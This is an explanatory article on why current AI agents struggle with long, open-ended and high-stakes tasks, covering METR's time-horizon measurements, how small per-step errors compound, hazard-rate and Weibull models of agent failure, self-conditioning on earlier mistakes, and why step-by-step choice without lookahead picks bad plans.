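# Why current AI agents struggle with open-ended tasks, long-term planning and high-stakes decisions

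## What an agent is, and what makes a task long, open-ended or high-stakes

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. A language model on its own turns text into more text, but an agent can also run programs, open files, search the web or send messages. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one, until it marks the task as done or reaches a limit on time or cost.

By 2026 the best agents could complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. They failed at other tasks of the same length, and the same agent sometimes succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next. Agents do better when a computer can check the answer than when a person has to judge it.

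### The loop and the software around it

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a small fix to a web shop's order page, where the date filter leaves out the last day's orders. The model receives the request and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. It first calls a tool to run the test suite. One test fails, and the result goes into the text that the model reads next. The model then opens the file that the failing test covers and finds a line that selects orders dated before the end date instead of on or before it. It changes `<` to `<=` and runs the tests again. They all pass, the model writes two sentences about the change, and the loop ends. In every turn, the model reads the current state, chooses an action with a tool, gets the result and continues. The full record of the turns is the agent's trajectory.

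The model produced only text, and another program followed the instructions in that text to work with the shop's files. That program is called the harness, though some developers call it a scaffold. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, stores notes and retries failed calls. A bad result can therefore come from a weak model or from a harness that gave a good model the wrong input.

How much the model and the harness each contribute is unsettled. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a preprint survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. It also lists the split between model and harness as an open measurement problem. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a milder effect when it moved its tests to new infrastructure in January 2026 and ran five models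 on the same tasks under both set-ups. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old set-up, while the other three models showed no significant difference. However, both set-ups are testing frameworks, and a harness tuned to one kind of work could matter more.

### Horizon, context and memory

"Long" can describe the task, the model or the whole system. A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it requires. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. A system has lasting memory if information from one step or session is still available in a later one.

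Chen and colleagues treat task length, context window size and lasting memory as logically independent. An agent can complete a long task with a short context window if the harness keeps replacing earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary. This practice is called compaction, and its risk is that the summary may omit something the agent needs later. A model with a very large window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. A chatbot that remembers a user's preference for metric units has lasting memory, even if it has never been given a long task.

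The word "dependent" matters in the definition of horizon. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems. Solving them all is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a long task because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

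### Open-ended and high-stakes

An open-ended task is one whose goal, method or standard of success nobody has fully specified in advance. Fixing the date filter is closed, since running the tests shows whether the fix works. "Find a research direction worth a year of the team's time" leaves all three open. Many tasks fall in between. A request to make a program thirty times faster leaves the method open, but success can be measured by timing the program.

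The standard of success is the hardest of these to supply afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* that the consequences of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any particular action. Other decisions rest on aesthetic or intuitive judgement, which is hard to score objectively.

A decision is high-stakes if its possible loss is large compared with its gain, or if nobody can undo it. Stakes depend on where the work is used and have little to do with how difficult it is. For example, changing `<` to `<=` is trivial on a developer's laptop but serious in a hospital system that selects which patients get a letter about an abnormal scan.

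Length, openness and stakes vary independently, as four jobs show:

- Moving a large, well-tested code library to a new version of its programming language, on a separate copy, is long but closed, and a failure costs little because the old copy still works.
- Suggesting a name for an internal tool is short and open, and nobody suffers from a dull name.
- Sending a large payment to a given account number takes two or three steps and has an exact standard of success, yet a wrong digit may lose the money for good.
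- Planning and running a hospital's change to a new patient-record system is long, open and high-stakes at once.

An agent's success on the first job is very little evidence that it would do well on the third. This matters because the best-known measure of agents covers only the length of tasks.

### How METR measures the length of task an agent can complete

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, because people rarely agree on how many steps a task has. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that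 converts data between two formats, with the rules inferred from examples alone, takes 56 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the remainder, researchers estimated the time. Agents then attempted every task several times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for outcomes that are either success or failure, against the logarithm of task length:

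p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives 0.8. With natural logarithms, an agent with h of two hours and β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a predicted 23% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

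A two-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

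The human in the comparison is also new to the job. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

The table gives 50% horizons on Time Horizon 1.1, the 228-task version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026. The first six values come from METR and predate a correction to its statistics in March 2026. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR staff member.

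| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
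| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The growth is hard to dispute, but the individual values near the bottom of the table are much less certain, and Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 also came close to passing the whole suite, which leaves too few failures to show where its success curve crosses 50%. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

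Growth rates also need careful interpretation. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. On the January 2026 suite, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days and found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

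METR revised its measure again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

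### Uneven success on real work

Agents can now do much that they couldn't in 2024, when GPT-4o completed five-minute tasks only about half the time. They have also improved outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI is assessing its own products here, though the estimates are not especially flattering.

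In the same data, success rates also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, so length could explain some of the difference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

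In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

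Part of that gap arises because METR times newcomers, while a company's estimates may reflect people who know the code. Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by the 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers leaves a factor of roughly two to seven, so a real shortfall probably remains. The calculation is rough because the 5-to-18 range rests on a handful of repairs and the benchmark side of Naam's comparison is a projection, not a measurement.

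In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

Systems that can do this much still succeed unevenly, and lack of skill only partly explains why. When METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it observed that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that any single step required.

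## How small error rates add up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail a long task, because its chances of success at each step multiply. If it gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that gets 99.9% right.

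In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps n an agent can complete at a given success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p: n = ln(s) / ln(p). An agent that is right 99% of the time can do 69 steps before its chance of success falls to one half, while one that is right 99.9% of the time can do 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is why scores on short questions can flatten while models keep completing longer tasks.

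The n in the formula counts only steps that depend on earlier ones, and many tasks have fewer of these than they appear to. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) limited the number of turns agents could take to find the fewest in which each task could be solved. Among the machine-generated tasks that the agents could solve, 94% needed three turns or fewer, because an agent can put dozens of independent commands into one script. They also built 105 tasks in segments, each of which needs a result from the segment before, and counted a run as a success only if it passed every segment. None of six models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of these tasks. To complete a six-segment task half the time, an agent needs an 89% chance of passing each segment.

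### What recovery changes

In most real work, an agent can recover from an error before it ruins the task. For example, an agent that breaks a program usually sees an error message and gets a chance to fix it. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave lasting damage. Its chance of finishing 100 steps without lasting damage rises from 37% to 90%.

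Real agents repair fewer than 90% of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 trajectories from desktop and web tasks, used two language models to mark the errors, and then checked every label by hand. The table gives the share of errors that each agent repaired without outside help. The last column applies that share to a hypothetical agent that errs on 1% of steps.

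| Model | Tasks | Errors repaired | Resulting success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (run in August 2025) | Web | 32.8% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 45.6% | 58% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 60.9% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 65.9% | 71% |

GPT-5 worked on different tasks with a different harness, so its low figure doesn't show that it is the worst of the four at recovering. The two Claude models did the same tasks, and the improvement between them is clear. Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78 steps.

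Repairing only some errors helped very little. In trajectories that contained errors, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some, and 21% when they repaired none. This roughly fits the multiplication model, in which one unrepaired error is enough to fail the task. However, about a fifth of tasks succeeded despite an unrepaired error, and 40% failed even when the agent had repaired every error the researchers had marked.

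### A constant failure rate and the 80% horizon

Real tasks rarely come in countable steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's unit, human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an attempt fails in the next unit of task length, given that it has not failed yet. If an agent's hazard rate is always r, its chance of completing a task of length t is

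S(t) = e^(−rt)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve, which gives t = −ln(p) / r. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon removes r:

t80 / t50 = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, however capable the agent. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of completing all three. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

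The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise.

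Later models are further from the prediction. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's S-shaped curve to the public results of individual runs. On that curve, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/β), where β is the slope, so each model's 80% horizon can be calculated from Zhao's values.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon on the fitted curve | Fitted ratio |
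|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 188 minutes | 61 minutes | 41 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 241 minutes | 78 minutes | 42 minutes | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 294 minutes | 95 minutes | 52 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 664 minutes | 214 minutes | 68 minutes | 0.10 |

Zhao estimates the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at 11 hours, compared with METR's figure of about 12, because their procedures differ. The model's 80% horizon is just over one hour. Across all ten leading models in the newer data, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon ranges from 0.10 to 0.25, below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate would give.

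The value for Opus 4.6 is as uncertain as its 50% horizon, since both are estimated from very few failures. Ten models deviate from a constant hazard rate in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all attempted much the same tasks. Still, a single constant hazard rate does not describe these results well. In practice, an agent's 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of task it can do reliably.

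### The Weibull refits

A ratio below 0.32 means that success falls off early, on short tasks, and then declines more slowly than a half-life would imply. Hamilton (2026) described this pattern with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change with time:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale and k sets how the hazard changes with task length. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, as a newborn's risk of death does after the first weeks. With k at 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

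Hamilton refitted METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the human professionals in the same data. Newer models had lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear trend with capability. He suggested that humans who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep a higher background rate of failure. He warned that the data are thin, especially for the older models.

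Ord soon changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026) that agents probably don't have a half-life. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but only an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would explain this, but Hamilton's fit gave the model a k similar to the others'.

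With a k of 0.6, the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/0.6) = 0.15, well inside the range of the ten recent models. Compared with a constant hazard, success is more likely under this Weibull curve on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less likely on shorter ones. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours had to be 99% reliable, it could handle tasks of about ten minutes under a constant hazard, but only 37 seconds under the Weibull curve.

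The existing data don't show which curve is more accurate at high success rates. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and nobody has enough results on easy tasks to say how long a task today's agents can complete that reliably.

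### Why a falling curve need not mean a falling risk

Hamilton and Ord interpret k below 1 to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. But the same curve can arise when the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, if some tasks are riskier than others.

Imagine that half of all tasks have a hazard rate of 0.1 failures an hour and the other half have a rate of 1.0. At the start, the average hazard is 0.55. After four hours, 67% of the attempts at the safer tasks are still going, but only 2% of the attempts at the riskier ones. The survivors are almost all working on safer tasks, so the average hazard among them is close to 0.1:

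(0.67 × 0.1 + 0.018 × 1.0) / (0.67 + 0.018) = 0.12

The aggregate hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.36 after one hour, 0.23 after two and 0.12 after four, even though neither rate has changed and so no agent has become less likely to fail as it worked. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. It is a realistic worry for METR's tasks because GPT-5's success varied widely among tasks of about two hours.

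In November 2026, Zhao proved the footnote's claim. Whenever the slope β of METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly that curve, and so can a mixture in which the hazard rises during every task. With a β of 0.8, for example, a within-task k of 0.8, 1 or 2 gives the same curve if the tasks differ in the right way. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases, because each task in METR's suite has a single length and nobody sees how an agent would have done on the first half of it.

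### What repeated runs can identify

Under some assumptions, running an agent several times on the same task provides the missing information. In the example above, the agent completes 34% of four-hour tasks on a single attempt. If it attempts each task twice, it succeeds both times on 45% (0.67 × 0.67) of the safer tasks and almost none of the riskier ones, which averages to 22%. It also completes 22% of eight-hour tasks on a single attempt, because at a constant hazard, two four-hour runs carry as much risk as one eight-hour run.

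The hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among runs that haven't yet failed. If it rises during a task, an agent is less likely to complete one eight-hour run than to complete both of two four-hour runs. A single run with the same chance of success as the two four-hour runs is therefore shorter than eight hours if the hazard rises, and longer if it falls. Zhao shows that under a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k within each task, the chance of two successes at length t equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. The factor 2^(1/k) is 2 when the hazard is constant and less than 2 when the hazard rises, which corresponds to 1/k below 1.

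For Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao estimates 1/k at 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.93. At that estimate, two successes on four-hour tasks are about as likely as one success on a 5.8-hour task, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao also compared only runs from separate batches, to guard against faults shared by runs that METR launched together. On this test, all five leading models in METR's older data release had intervals entirely below 1. In the newer release, three of the five models with enough such runs did, and Opus 4.6 narrowly failed to. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured with people, none of ten leading models had an interval entirely below 1.

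No interval in the main analyses lay entirely above 1, so the repeated runs don't support Ord's declining hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker because it depends on the assumptions that runs of the same task are independent, that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Even if these hold, the result may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao is the preprint's sole author and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code. A direct test would run an agent repeatedly on versions of the same task cut off at different lengths.

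### Following errors step by step

Made-up tasks allow something close to that test, because researchers can set the number of steps and check each one. The largest such study in this debate, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), used 10,664 trajectories from nine models. The models had to keep account balances, follow a variable through reassignments, apply edits to text, or use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Mittal tested whether success fell geometrically (the p^n formula), suddenly at a threshold, or in a straight line as tasks got longer. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then dropped.

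The hidden-chain results suggest that the error rate was not constant, even though a constant rate fit best of the three shapes. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at four links, 67% of the time at eight and 27% at sixteen. A constant rate that gives 67% at eight links would give 82% at four and 45% at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B fell even faster, from 87% at eight links to 13% at sixteen, where a constant rate would give 76%. The measured percentages are rough, since their rounding suggests about 15 attempts at each length.

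Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third, and calls this a rising hazard. But a hazard rate counts only attempts that have not yet failed. If an agent writes down a wrong balance early on, its later balances may be wrong even when it does the new arithmetic correctly, so earlier errors may explain part of the fall.

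The study's tasks are also artificial, and its models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by 2026. It projects 42% success on eight-step benchmark tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is 2%, so that projection doesn't follow from the formula. But later models also show steep drops. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5 variants fell from 93% to 7% as simulated physical tasks grew longer.

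Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard separately for each part of a job done by one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The model worked through 400 records. For each one, it had to update a count, add two numbers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. In 20 runs, it never got the count wrong. Its error rate on the additions showed no clear rise, but its hazard on the repeated-code check rose about sixfold after step 200, from 0.0019 to 0.011 per step.

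The later steps were harder in one respect, because the model had to recall codes from further back and tell more of them apart. An agent's risk of failure can therefore rise, fall or stay level within a single run, depending on what the remaining steps require. A single value of k for a whole suite of tasks averages over these differences.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, apart from the shared difficulty of a task. But an early error by a language model can make later ones more likely, even in steps that don't use the wrong result. A model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text that already contains mistakes is likely to contain more. An agent reads the record of its earlier steps before each new one, so its mistakes become part of the text it continues.

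Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To avoid counting the same error twice, the researchers scored a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong.

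All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level because the text was longer. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

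Making models larger fixed the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but still got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

Several experiments from 2026 found related effects, mostly in small or open-weight models:

- *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into models' earlier turns and measured performance losses of 10% to 62%. The experimenters chose the wrong answers at random, so a mistake need not be the model's own to do harm.
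- *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models lost 6.1 percentage points when they saw their own failed program, while correct solutions to other problems did no harm. The loss disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.
- Serval changed one of Qwen3-8B's earlier counts to a number that was ten too high. The model carried the error forward in 20 of 20 runs. When a correct count preceded each new record, it returned to the right number in all 20, usually within one step.

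The harness can interrupt this process. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small agents tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed, and telling them not to did not help. When the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of the error, exact repeats fell to zero. Sinha and colleagues improved their models' accuracy by showing them only the most recent turns, which works for a running total because only the latest total matters. Deleting old text removes mistakes but may also remove information the agent needs, and on Mittal's tasks, a shortened history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer.

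Writing out intermediate reasoning before each answer had a larger effect. With this "thinking" turned on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also let models do far more work in one turn. At 80% accuracy or better, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six.

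Current leading agents do reason in this way, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in them than in the models where researchers first measured it, but it may not have disappeared. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. The thinking models could ignore their earlier answers, and did, because every word and number they needed was still in the text. Agents often lack that advantage. An agent that has overwritten a file, for example, may no longer have the information it needs to start again.

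## Why agents choose bad plans and fail to revise them

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps. To plan well, it has to predict what its actions will do, compare whole sequences of actions, put subgoals in an order that works, and revise the plan when a prediction turns out wrong.

A puzzle with three blocks shows why order matters. Block C is on block A, block B is next to them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If it moves C to the table and then puts A on B, it has achieved half the goal, but it must take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, it has achieved the other half, but A is now at the bottom of the pile. In the shortest solution, the agent first puts C on the table, which achieves neither half of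 the goal, then puts B on C and A on B.

### The best next step and the best sequence

The simplest way to choose actions is one at a time. The agent scores each available action by how good it looks now, takes the best one and repeats. An agent with lookahead works out where each action leads and scores the whole sequence. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest journey made up of two flights:

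| First flight | Price | Cheapest onward flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Lyon | £40 | £220 | £260 |
| To Paris | £50 | £200 | £250 |
| To Madrid | £90 | £60 | £150 |

An agent that chooses step by step buys the £40 ticket to Lyon, then the cheapest flight from there. It pays £260 in total, which is the most expensive way to make the journey. An agent with lookahead adds up the prices before it buys anything, and pays £150.

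The first agent could still give up the Lyon ticket and start again via Madrid. It would then pay £190 in total, £70 less than if it carried on. But an agent that compares only the onward flights from Lyon never reconsiders its decision to go via Lyon.

Considering more options at once doesn't solve the problem. Beam search, a common method, keeps several partial sequences and drops those with the worst scores so far. If it can keep only two, it keeps Lyon and Paris and drops Madrid before the £60 flight enters the comparison.

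*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) proves that such losses have no upper limit. If the onward flight from Lyon cost £10,000, an agent choosing step by step would still buy the ticket to Lyon. A wider beam would keep Madrid as an option in this example, but would drop it if there were enough other cheap first flights.

Lookahead fails too if the important consequences lie beyond the last step the agent considers. For a task of H steps and an agent that looks k steps ahead, Wang and colleagues construct cases in which the agent loses at least

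R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

compared with the best possible sequence. R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each reward in these cases comes one step later than the agent can see. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 100-step task can miss 24 of them. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often real tasks have this shape.

### Lookahead when the results of actions are known

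Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using questions that an agent answers by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about connected people, places and things. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the agent goes from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. For each question, the researchers supplied part of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer. They ran four 2024 models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) and changed only the method of choosing the next link.

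Their own method, FLARE, searches ahead before every step. A language model proposes up to eight actions, and the program simulates 16 sequences of up to three steps. It decides which branch to simulate next by picking the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + 1.4 × √(ln N / (n(a) + 1))

Q(a) is the average score of the sequences that included that action, N is the number of simulations so far, and n(a) is how many of them tried the action. The second term is larger for actions that have been tried less often. After ten simulations, it adds 0.67 to an action tried nine times and 1.50 to one tried once. A language model scores the finished sequences by comparing them with each other, and each score counts towards every action in its sequence. The agent then takes only the first step of the best option and plans again from its new position.

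The table shows averages over three question sets, except for the last column, which covers only the CWQ set. A trap is a first step that initially scores near the top but leads to a worse result than another available step.

| Method | Chose a trap first | First error at step | Recovered after first error | Correct answers on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
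| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Agents that chose step by step usually went wrong at the first or second decision and almost never recovered. Lookahead helped with both problems. With FLARE, a lookahead method, the smallest model beat step-by-step GPT-4o in five of six comparisons. Agents using FLARE still recovered from fewer than a third of their first errors, and their remaining failures more often came from looping or stopping too soon.

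When the researchers forced every method to start with a correct step, the methods performed equally well, which suggests that the first decision explains most of the difference between them. Every method failed when forced to start with a trap, but that result is less informative because a trap may cut off every route to the answer. The trap rates also exaggerate the contrast between methods, because an action counts as a trap only if it already looks good to an agent choosing step by step.

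The study's main weakness is its account of reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat a model's written reasoning as a way of choosing the step that looks best now, and conclude that reasoning isn't planning. But a model can also compare several sequences of steps in writing before it acts, and newer models often do. In the study's own test on 200 simulated household tasks, an agent that reasoned before acting and was trained with reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts) succeeded 77.4% of the time. FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, a difference of less than one task.

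The tests were also short and unusually predictable. Questions in CWQ typically need two to four links, and the same action always had the same result. The lookahead agents could simulate actions with the true rules and score the outcomes. In ordinary work, an agent has to guess how a customer will reply or what else a code change will affect, and the study can't show how much lookahead helps when those guesses are wrong.

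### Where longer tasks break down

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that starts with tasks agents can do and makes them longer. A task's length is the smallest number of actions that would complete it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions to do it.

The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. For operating-system and database tasks, they added steps that every correct solution had to include, such as checking a file's permissions before changing them. For web tasks and tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, they combined separate tasks into one. For example, an agent might have to find customers' opinions of a brush and then the totals of two orders. These parts don't depend on each other, so a failure may come more from losing track of several requests than from planning poorly far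 ahead.

In all four domains, success fell sharply beyond some task length, but that length varied. Web agents failed after very small extensions, while agents working with operating systems and databases held up for longer. The robot tasks became hard with any added length. As these tasks grew over four lengths, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. GPT-5 mini's fell from 93% to 41% with the first extension, and later to 7%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only nine tasks at each length, each run three times.

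The robot results provide little evidence about whether agents revise their plans, because these agents had no chance to. The model wrote the complete list of movements in advance, and the simulator carried it out. One of the model's errors was to have the gripper reach for a second cube while it still held the first.

The web agents could see the result of every action, but some still didn't revise their plans. One had to report the total of a customer's latest cancelled order as part of a combined task. It twice left the order page for the shop's video games without noting the total. At step 32 it found the total, $365.42, but wrote that it would report it after visiting the video games, and left again. It reached the 60-step limit without giving an answer.

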